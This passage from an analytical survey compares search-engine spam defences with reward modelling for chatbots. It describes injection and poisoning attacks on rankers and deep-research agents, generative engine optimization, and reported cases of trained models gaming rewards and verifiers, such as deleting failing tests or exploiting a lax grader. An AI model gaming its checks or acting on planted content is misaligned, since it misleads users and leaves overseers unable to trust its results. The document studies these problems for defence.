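| Clean web passages flagged | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Clean finance passages flagged | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary sentences missed, 2019 TREC queries | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Hateful sentences missed, 2019 TREC queries | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Injected queries missed, 2019 TREC queries | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Injected queries missed, scientific claims | 0.3 | 11.6 |

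Both detectors were nearly perfect on the kind of data used to train them. But the hate-speech detector missed about a quarter of the ordinary sentences, and it flagged 12.6% of clean finance passages, or more than 7,000 of the 57,638 in that collection. Tamber and Lin suspect it flagged them because the coarse language of internet forums resembles injected abuse. The hate-speech detector also missed far more injected queries among scientific claims than the other detector, although both had been trained on injected queries in the same way.

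The detector trained on ordinary sentences generalized better, but it missed 8.9% of ordinary sentences and 12.7% of hateful ones in a collection of research on COVID-19. Even its low rate of false alarms adds up. Flagging 1.2% of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages would remove about 106,000, nearly all of them honest. (Search engines can also look for spam across whole sites, which gives them more evidence than a single passage does.)

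### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these tests used attacks designed before the defence existed. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and tries to get around it. The fluent triggers were already adaptive in a simple way, because the search for them also rewarded natural wording. An attacker could likewise add a detector's output to the search.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured how much of an attack's success an attacker can recover by adapting to a defence. The attack added one poisoned passage for each target query to a collection of 361,000 passages. Without a defence, 84.6% of the poisoned passages reached the top ten. A reranker cut this to 73.2%, but an attacker who took the reranker into account raised it to 79.4%, reversing more than half of the reduction. Combining several defences cut the rate to 67.3%, and adapting to them raised it to 71.6%,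 reversing about a quarter of the reduction. However, the combined defences made the system about six times slower.

*ProGRank* (2026), which proposes a defence that needs no retraining, notes that adaptive poisoning weakened many earlier defences in benchmark tests. Of adversarial training, certificates and detectors, only certificates should hold against an attacker who knows the defence, provided the proof is correct and the attacker makes only the kinds of edits it covers.

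### Compared with repairing a formula

BM25 also guarantees that, when $k_1 = 1.2$, no word can add more than 2.2 times its IDF to a document's score, however often it is repeated. This holds even when the author knows the formula, and it requires no attack examples, random samples or extra computing time. TrustRank provides a similar guarantee by sending PageRank's random jumps only to trusted sites, which leaves any isolated link farm with no score to pass on, however its pages link to each other.

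Both repairs generalized because they changed what could affect the score, but each worked against only one kind of manipulation. Authors could still use more words or get links from trusted sites. Other repairs to hand-crafted systems, such as lists of spammers' domain names, were as narrow as a classifier trained on PRADA.

Training on a mixture of attacks falls somewhere between these. It can protect a ranker against some manipulations that engineers haven't described exactly, which a limit on word counts can't do. But it doesn't guarantee a maximum like 2.2 for an attacker, and engineers have to measure its side effects after training.

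Even when a fix is written in plain English, people have to run the model to find out how well it follows the new rule and which legitimate passages it now marks down. Tamber and Lin's stricter prompt also told GPT-4o to give a 0 to passages with harmful, irrelevant content. On the 2019 TREC queries, the share of passages with hateful sentences that received a perfect grade fell from 24.0% to 0.9%, but 16.9% still received at least a 2.

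## Learned spam classifiers against mass-produced AI text

The detectors in those experiments judged each passage by its text alone. A search engine can also use information about which site a page comes from, what else that site has published and who links to it. This information is more useful when language models write the spam, because the text may look the same as an honest page's. Most of the evidence about live search comes from Google, journalists and search marketers, while researchers have mostly tested detectors in the laboratory.

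### Judging a site instead of matching a query

A ranker estimates how well a page fits a query, while a spam classifier estimates whether a page or site should be eligible to rank for any query. The shop selling cold remedies doesn't answer the pharmacy query, but it isn't spam. A site with 50,000 generated articles about prescriptions may well be spam, even if one of them answers that query.

A spam verdict doesn't depend on the query, so the search engine can work it out in advance from months of evidence about the whole site. The table gives examples of evidence other than wording. Most come from Google's spam policies, which describe forbidden practices but not what Google's software measures.

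| Evidence | What might suggest spam | What might explain it innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing rate | Thousands of new pages appear in a few days | A shop has put its catalogue online |
| Site history | Casino pages appear on a former school's domain | A new owner has started an original site |
| Links | Many links come from sites that sell them | A sponsor has paid for a link and marked it as paid |
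| Duplication | Many sites carry the same text with synonyms swapped | Newspapers have printed the same agency report |

None of these clues is conclusive alone, so a classifier has to combine them. If one new site in 100 is spam, the odds that a new site is spam are 1 to 99. If spam sites are 20 times as likely as legitimate ones to publish thousands of pages in a week, and ten times as likely to use an expired domain, a site that does both has odds of 200 to 99, or a 67% chance of being spam, assuming the two clues are independent. A learned classifier estimates such weights from sites that people have labelled. If generated articles read as well as those on legitimate sites, their wording doesn't change the odds, and the classifier has to rely on other clues.

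Google also presumes that a new page matches the overall quality of its domain. This lets Google judge a page that has no record yet, but it also gives people a reason to buy space on respected sites. Google has a separate policy against publishing other people's pages on a site mainly to exploit that site's standing.

### SpamBrain

Google has used its learned spam classifier, SpamBrain, since 2018. SpamBrain uses more than text; Google (2022) announced in December 2022 that the classifier could now detect sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass links on. Google then cancelled the credit from those links.

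The public figures on SpamBrain's performance all come from Google. Google (2022) said that SpamBrain identified nearly six times more spam sites in 2021 than in 2020. It also reported a 70% fall in spam on hacked sites and a 75% fall in gibberish on hosting platforms. According to Search Engine Land's *Google webspam report*, Google said that SpamBrain caught five times more spam sites in 2022 than in 2021, and 200 times more than at its launch.

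These counts don't show whether SpamBrain was keeping up with spam. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of the 100 spam sites on the web one year and 450 of 1,000 the next. It catches five times as many the second year, but the number it misses rises from 10 to 550.

Google also said that 99% of visits from its search results in 2022 were "spam-free". This figure is closer to what searchers experience, but it depends on how Google defines spam and how well it can recognise spam that its systems missed. It also covers a period almost entirely before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

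### Why the rule ignores who wrote the page

Google decided not to ban machine-written pages in response to ChatGPT. Writing for its search quality team, Sullivan and Nelson (2023) said that appropriate use of AI doesn't break the company's rules, and noted that publishers have long used automation. They treated automation, including AI, as spam only when its main purpose was to manipulate rankings.

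In March 2024 Google replaced its policy on "automatically-generated content" with its policy on scaled content abuse, which applies to people and machines alike. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) says the change was made because spammers' methods had become more sophisticated and it wasn't always clear whether automation alone had produced a bad page. A rule based on authorship would have required Google to settle that question first. It would also have missed pages that people write for content farms and banned useful automated pages such as weather reports.

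Scale matters because thousands of pointless articles can crowd out better pages on a whole subject, while one does little harm. Software can also measure scale, at least until spammers split the work across several sites. Google evidently expects them to try this, since its policy lists creating multiple sites to hide the scale of an operation as an example of abuse.

Purpose is much harder to judge, because an honest publisher can leave the same kinds of evidence as a spammer. Google says it also uses human reviewers where needed. In its guidance on AI content, Google warns that generating many pages without adding value may break the policy, and refers authors to the instructions its raters use for recognising pages with little effort or originality. A human rater can often tell that a 900-word article about a television series doesn't give the date of the next season. But this judgement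 is slow, so Google needs software that can approximate it.

### Why older cues no longer work

Filters for cheap text used to look for bad grammar, repeated phrases and passages copied from other sites. Text from a language model has none of these by default, and a model can produce a hundred articles on one subject that share few phrases. The content farms of the Panda era had to pay for each article, and a model removes most of that cost. Some neural rankers also score machine-written text higher than human-written text, which may even help these pages rank.

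Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, reports on Google research suggesting that content-quality filters may no longer be enough. Perplexity filters, for example, can remove the wrong text. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, compared 300 snippets from forums and similar sites with 300 that had promotional text added by a language model. The altered snippets usually had lower perplexity, so a filter that removed the oddest text would have thrown out more real people's comments than planted advertising.

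### The record in 2026

Google now revises its spam systems several times a year. The update it began releasing in August 2026 was its third that year and applied to all languages, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Begins Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that there had been four by early October and that the interval between them had shrunk to 37 days. More frequent updates could mean that Google is responding to spam faster or that the amount of spam has grown.

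In May, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers, but this added no new rules, according to PPC Land. Ticong's (2026) *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* reports that the clarification followed a BBC investigation, which found that misleading pages could influence AI Overviews and other chatbots. Google said it had already been enforcing these rules. But it hadn't said whether it would do so through SpamBrain, human reviewers or a dedicated update, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, published during the June update.

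The best-measured change is a drop in citations of self-ranking lists, such as an article on the ten best accounting programs whose publisher puts its own program first. Lily Ray, a search consultant, found that AI Overviews' citations of such lists had fallen by 38%. In her sample of 100 searches for business software, 83% of the Google AI answers that cited a company's self-ranking list did not recommend that company. The lists still had some influence, but it may have benefited the competitors they named.

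These figures come from Ray, a search marketer with a commercial interest in them because she advises companies that Google has penalised. They don't show the cause, which could equally be a spam classifier demoting the lists or Google changing how its model chooses sources. They also cover only one field, business software.

Other evidence from live systems is less favourable. In an experiment reported in October, researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week (Southern, 2026, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*). The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect, which makes sense because those posts, unlike the ones about the invented concept, had to compete with genuine pages.

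### Detecting pages optimized for generative search

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or editing pages so that generative search will cite them. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can recognise such pages from their text. They built a benchmark of 3,200 pages for 400 queries about health, finance, technology and travel. The 1,200 ordinary pages were human originals, versions with machine-corrected grammar, and articles written by a language model. The other 2,000 were optimized using one of eight families of methods, including one in which people did the editing.

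The usual score for such detectors is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pages that are actually optimized) with recall (the share of optimized pages that get flagged). The best existing method scored 0.880 out of 1, but flagging every page in the test set would have scored 0.770.

Some detectors were recognising machine writing rather than optimization. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, scored 0.876 but flagged about 81% of unoptimized machine-written pages, against 4% of human-written ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a related weakness, catching 98.7% of pages altered by one aggressive method but only 3.7% of those that people had optimized by hand.

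Chu and colleagues reduced this problem by training on pairs. Let $z$ be the detector's score for a page before it is converted to a probability. To the ordinary classification loss $L_{cls}$ they added two penalties, averaged over the pairs:

$$L = L_{cls} + \max\big(0,\; 2 - (z_{opt} - z_{orig})\big) + |z_{pol} - z_{orig}|$$

The first penalty is the amount by which the score gain from optimizing a page falls short of 2. The second is the amount by which the score changes when only the grammar is polished. If an original page scores −1, its optimized version 0.4 and its polished version −0.7, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.3. Training then raises the optimized version's score and brings the polished version's closer to the original's. With ModernBERT as the detector, this raised F1 from 0.862 to 0.944.

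In a separate test on 281 pairs of original and optimized pages, the detector caught 250 of the optimized pages (89.0%) and wrongly flagged three of the originals. Its accuracy was 93.95%, and 98.8% of the pages it flagged were optimized.

The researchers then ran the classifier on live pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 898 of 10,095 pages, or 8.9%. Among pages that stated when they were last modified, the flagged share rose from 7.0% for 2024 to 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

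This rise may not mean optimization is spreading. On the benchmark, the improved detector still flagged unoptimized pages about 11 percentage points more often when a machine had written them. The test on 281 pairs couldn't reveal this error because all its originals dated from before October 2022. If the machine-written share of the web grew from 10% to 60%, false alarms alone could add about five points to the estimate. Chu and colleagues also caution that fewer than a fifth of the pages had a usable date, and that an optimized page isn't necessarily false or harmful. A flag from their detector is therefore a poor reason to remove a page.

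### Defending the answer

An engine can also keep optimized pages in its index and try to limit their influence on the answer. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* against seven methods of rewriting a page to attract citations. For each query, they rewrote one of ten candidate pages without changing its facts. A reranker then chose five of the ten pages, and a language model wrote an answer from those five.

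Their defence, GEO Defender, works at both stages. They trained an addition to the reranker on pairs, so that it would place honest pages above rewritten ones while changing the order of the honest pages as little as possible. They also gave the language model written advice about which sources to trust. Another model compiled this advice by comparing cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed.

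Li and colleagues' defence reduced the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source from 50.3% to 6.2%, averaged over five language models. A perplexity filter left it at 50.0%. The defence didn't make the models avoid all sources, since they used 94% as much evidence from honest pages as they did when nobody had rewritten anything, compared with 88% without the defence. The researchers built it from only 36 examples, but it worked on four rewriting methods they hadn't used to build it.

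These are strong laboratory results, but the main comparison doesn't include how often the models cited each page before it was rewritten. If they had cited the original in 40% of answers, cutting that to 6% would remove the unfair advantage and also make a page whose facts were still correct much less visible than before. An honest author who adds statistics and sources to an article makes much the same changes as these attacks. The seven attacks also weren't designed to evade this defence, and attackers who adapt usually recover part of their success.

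### A comment on someone else's page

Site-level evidence helps little when the manipulation is a short comment on a respectable site. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that companies selling peptides had been spamming a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence AI answers. Reddit has a long history and an enormous number of genuine links, and its publishing rate is extremely high because millions of people use it. Google can't sensibly demote the whole site, and its policy on exploiting a host's reputation exempts forums.

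Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured how much effect such a comment could have. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open "deep-research" agents, which run many searches for one question and write a report with citations. They found that the same few community pages kept appearing, so an attacker could choose a page in advance without knowing what anyone would ask.

To avoid polluting the web, the researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the snippet for one such page. In one case, they added a recommendation for a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin. When the altered page came up, the agents named the planted product or business in 38% to 51% of their reports. Across all reports, including those where the page didn't come up, the rate was 22% to 37%.

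The paper reports no defence that worked without drawbacks, but the case is weaker for some defences than for others:

- **Blocking community sites** stops the attack. The researchers say it also harms the reports, yet the measured loss was tiny, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that the scale misses what people value in first-hand advice, which is plausible but untested.
- **Asking a language model to screen each community page** would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls. The researchers give this cost but no figures for how many planted comments it would catch, so it remains a possibility.
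- **Training a classifier** would require labelled examples of planted and genuine comments, which nobody had collected. It could also remove honest comments that happen to praise a product.
- **Checking the finished report** didn't help. A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled each other.

The simulation also left out moderators, who might have deleted the comment before a search engine found it. Reddit has evidence that Google lacks, such as which accounts posted or upvoted a comment. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that AI tools helped Reddit cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly two million fake votes a day. But a spammer may not need fake votes to succeed with one old account and 13 well-chosen words.

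### Whether classifiers have kept pace

Learned classifiers have probably kept pace with crude spam, such as gibberish and hacked pages, where Google reported large falls even before 2023. They may also be coping with sites that publish generated articles by the thousand, because such sites leave evidence that better writing doesn't hide. An engineer could list and count much of this evidence, such as publishing rates and copied passages, but a classifier has the advantage of learning how to weigh it together. Classifiers seem weakest against small, fluent additions to reputable pages, where neither the site nor the wording looks unusual. These judgements rest on indirect evidence, since nobody outside Google can measure how much spam SpamBrain misses.

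To measure how much spam reaches users, outsiders would need a random sample of the results people actually see, including those SpamBrain had passed as clean. People who didn't know how SpamBrain had classified the pages would then label each one using a fixed definition of spam. If 1% of results were spam, a sample of 10,000 would estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, and repeating this every few months would show whether the rate was rising. A similar sample of demoted pages would show how many honest sites Google penalises by mistake. The spam scores that Google may have to share with competitors could help, but outsiders would still have to check whether they were correct.

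AI answers can change from one day to the next, so they also need to be measured over time. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* that four of the five academic studies they compared used fixed offline collections, while companies that sell optimization track live answers continuously. They call for outside audits of live systems and for measures of how long a promoted product keeps appearing. If researchers recorded when each piece of spam went online and when it stopped influencing answers, they could compare how quickly engines repair different kinds of exploit.

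## How far learned reward models behave the same way

Nobody outside Google can measure how often its learned signals reward the wrong pages, but researchers have measured the equivalent for chatbots. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments and one developer's reports on its own models.

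### The same loss with answers in place of pages

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. In the form given by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_0$ to answer $y_1$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\big)}$$

A reward model $R$ models the probability that answer $y_0$ is preferred to answer $y_1$ for prompt $x$ as $\sigma\big(R(x,y_0)-R(x,y_1)\big)$, the same S-shaped function of a score difference that pairwise rankers use. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, so the loss is also the same, with a prompt in place of the query and answers in place of pages. A reward model can therefore learn shortcuts for the same reason a ranker does.

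*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) treats the chatbot as a retriever that supplies answers and the reward model as a reranker that scores them. But a reranker only sorts pages, while a reward model's scores change the system that writes the answers, so the chatbot is more like a page's author. In the closest search experiment, Mordo and colleagues trained a language model on a ranker's output.

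### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimization increases. Human grading would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized answers against a small one, and checked the results with the large one.

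The simplest method, called best-of-$n$, has a language model write $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the large model's score follows

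$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best of 10 answers has a true score of 0.90, the best of 1,000 has 1.25, and the best of 60,000 has only 1.16. The small model's own score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

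Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, but not once they become far longer than any the reward model was trained on. Random errors in the reward model don't explain the fall. If its score were the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance (both normally distributed), half of any gain in score would be real on average, so more optimization would still help.

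The ranking contests didn't produce a curve like this. Their pages mostly began relevant and stayed relevant, so the contests may have covered only its early part. The reward-model experiment used another model to measure "true" quality, so it can't show the harm done by answers that would also fool people.

### Larger models, ensembles and retraining

In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage. More recent results suggest that neither removes it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable true score grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The exact formula is uncertain, because $\log M$ fitted the results almost equally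 well for their smallest reward model, but growth is slow under both formulas.

Larger reward models don't always resist gaming better, either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good answer and one that exploited a known weakness. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. Tamber and Lin similarly found that larger rankers didn't consistently resist inserted text better.

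An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, so that an answer can't win by fooling just one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this helps. If $J$ models each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

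If five models' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of 0.5, their average has an error variance of $0.6\sigma^2$. With 100 models it is still $0.505\sigma^2$, because averaging can't cancel errors that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, since the models agree on it. Comparing two neural rankers to find suspicious pages has the same limitation. CRAFT's inserted sentences worked on several rankers, so those rankers might all place a page higher than it deserves.

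Developers can also collect new comparisons on the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model, much as engineers retrain a ranker on new spam. Wolf and colleagues tried this for four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Heavy optimization drove the true score below zero after one round, but the score stayed positive after four. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, though improvements slowed after about three rounds and some over-optimization remained. A chatbot that had already learned to exploit an earlier reward model was hard to repair, so restarting from the original chatbot each round was the most reliable choice.

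Retraining a reward model might sometimes make its errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show mathematically that a chatbot's answers influence the next reward model because they become its training data. Ordinary training ignores this influence, which can create a loop in which the chatbot exploits an error and the new data reinforces it. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Navboost has a related problem because it learns only from clicks on results that Google chose to show.

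### Length, style and what replaces them

Rankers and reward models both have a length bias, but usually in opposite directions. Fayyaz and colleagues found that dense retrievers favour short documents. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes preference models that favour long answers, bulleted lists and vague statements that touch on many points. These models may have learned to use length as a proxy for quality because longer answers in the training data tended to be more complete. Rankers also prefer literal matches. The nearest equivalent in reward models would be a preference for answers that share words with the prompt, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies as one of five possible biases.

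In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also favoured confident wording. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Some models' scores also depended on which language model's style an answer resembled, much as some rankers prefer machine-written text.

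Fein and colleagues tried to correct the reward model's biases by removing one direction from its internal vectors, as Huang and colleagues did with passage vectors. This reduced the biases towards length, confidence and position, but was much less effective against the preferences for particular models' styles and for answers that agree with the user.

Repairing one bias in a reward model can introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a bias has been removed or replaced. To find out, developers have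 to use the corrected reward model for training or selection and examine the resulting answers. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed reported enough evidence to tell. It is also unknown whether the repairs to rankers' shortcuts replaced one bias with another, because nobody tested how authors would respond to them.

### Rewards from rules and tests

The closest equivalent of a hand-crafted signal is a reward computed by a rule or test, such as whether a maths answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, calls such checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company avoided neural reward models entirely for reasoning tasks because, during large-scale reinforcement learning, they were open to reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended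 improvement. It adds that retraining them would have needed a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

The training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in that paper, shows that a rule can withstand a lot of optimization. The rule scored about 5.3 million answers, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the model was learning to solve problems. DeepSeek used a learned reward model for helpfulness in the later DeepSeek-R1, because no rule could identify the right answer. But it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

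This supports hand-crafted rewards only for some tasks. Checking against the correct answer works well because it measures nearly what the developer wants. BM25 is just as easy to understand, but it measures word counts. No search engine has a list of correct rankings for billions of queries to check against.

Learned reward models also vary a lot. *SeekJudge* (2026) compared three of them in training agents to use a computer. For one model, a rule-based check of the finished task failed to confirm 25.0 percentage points of the rise in reward, compared with only 4.2 and 2.9 points for the other two.

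Models also exploit tests that leave something unchecked. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave models puzzles that required a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the right label for each train, which passed the check. Only models trained on automatically checked rewards did this. In a coding exercise in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the grader accepted any program whose own test function ran without an error. The trained model exploited this in 49.8% of cases, but a change to the training method cut the rate to almost zero. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) notes that agents can also earn full marks by deleting the tests they fail.

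As with BM25, people who can read a test can often find the flaw and fix it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding a checker many odd inputs before training begins. In the hardening study, researchers used weaker models to repair tests, which made the tests harder for stronger agents to cheat. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to write strings of complicated code that overwhelmed a language model used in part of the check, and adding a style check stopped it.

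Rubrics fall between rules and learned rewards. A person or model writes a readable list of criteria, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each one. *AutoRule* (2025) reports that rewards based on such written rules resisted reward hacking on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the grader matters a great deal. They trained a chatbot on medical and science questions and tracked the criteria that the grader judged it had newly met. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the share of these judgments that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

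The two graders made similar mistakes. They often gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that were on the right subject but lacked the required claim. Neural rankers make the second mistake when they rank a page higher for containing a sentence about the query's subject, even though the page doesn't answer the query.

A stronger grader didn't fix gaps in the rubric. Even when the chatbot was trained with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained chatbot's answers were more complete than the original's but less accurate and less concise. Content farms similarly published articles that contained all the right words.

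### Authors and training algorithms as optimizers

Search looks safer than reward modelling in several ways. One is that a site owner gets slow, unclear feedback on each edit, while a training algorithm gets an exact score for every answer, and each of its steps builds on the last. This accumulation of steps probably matters more than the number of trials. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the expected error from picking the best-scoring of $K$ answers is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$, so the limit for a million answers is only 1.4 times the limit for a thousand. But this holds only while the reward model's errors stay within the assumed range, and reinforcement learning keeps moving the chatbot towards answers where the errors may fall outside it.

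Competition also limits what an author can gain. A page in first place can't rise any further with a higher score, and an honest page that answers the query well can still beat it. DeepSeek's training method compares each answer with 15 others to the same question, but the same model writes all of them. If they all use the same trick, comparing them won't reveal it. Competition has drawbacks too, since Mordo and colleagues' model won far more contests after training against rivals than after training alone.

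A search engine can also demote a page it has ranked too high, and it can check the text against links, clicks and the site's history. These signals and a language model make different errors, so combining them should help more than averaging several similar reward models. An exploit on one page leaves other pages unchanged, whereas a chatbot that learns an exploit may use it in every conversation.

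Other differences make search look more vulnerable to gaming. Developers control the optimizer that trains a chatbot, so they can limit how far it moves from its original behaviour, stop training early, or return to a saved copy, as Wolf and colleagues did between rounds. Google can't limit how much authors change their pages or make them start again. Developers can also test a chatbot before releasing it, while many search exploits first appear on the live web.

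Search engines have faced deliberate manipulation since the 1990s, from people who share tricks and can buy links or old domains. Gao and colleagues warn that the models they studied were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that could.

### Two readings of the search record

On a hopeful reading, a flawed learned proxy such as a reward model can stay useful if developers correct it faster than new exploits do harm. Google has used RankBrain since 2015 and has added newer models, spam classifiers and human ratings rather than wait for a ranker that nobody could game. The retraining experiment also supports this reading, because each round left less for the chatbot to exploit.

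Google's success is hard to judge from outside. People kept using it during a 2020 experiment in which Google deliberately made its results worse, so continued use doesn't show that its results stayed good. Google also never relied on learned signals alone, and its hand-crafted signals may explain much of its success.

A sceptic could object that search shows little about stronger optimizers, because search engineers had months to respond to people who worked slowly and with poor information. Two experiments weaken this objection, because they suggest that greater size alone doesn't make a model much better at exploiting its reward. Mahmoud and colleagues saw about the same growth in exploitation in chatbots with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues found that a larger chatbot didn't over-optimize more than a smaller one. But neither experiment involved a model that tried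 to deceive its grader, and an exploit can emerge and spread during training before anyone has looked at the answers.

The sceptical reading seems stronger for training runs without frequent human checks, and the hopeful one for systems that people can inspect and correct between rounds. Search may soon provide better evidence, because authors can now train models on a ranker's outputs too. If many of them do, search engines will have to correct their signals against optimizers much more like those used to train chatbots.
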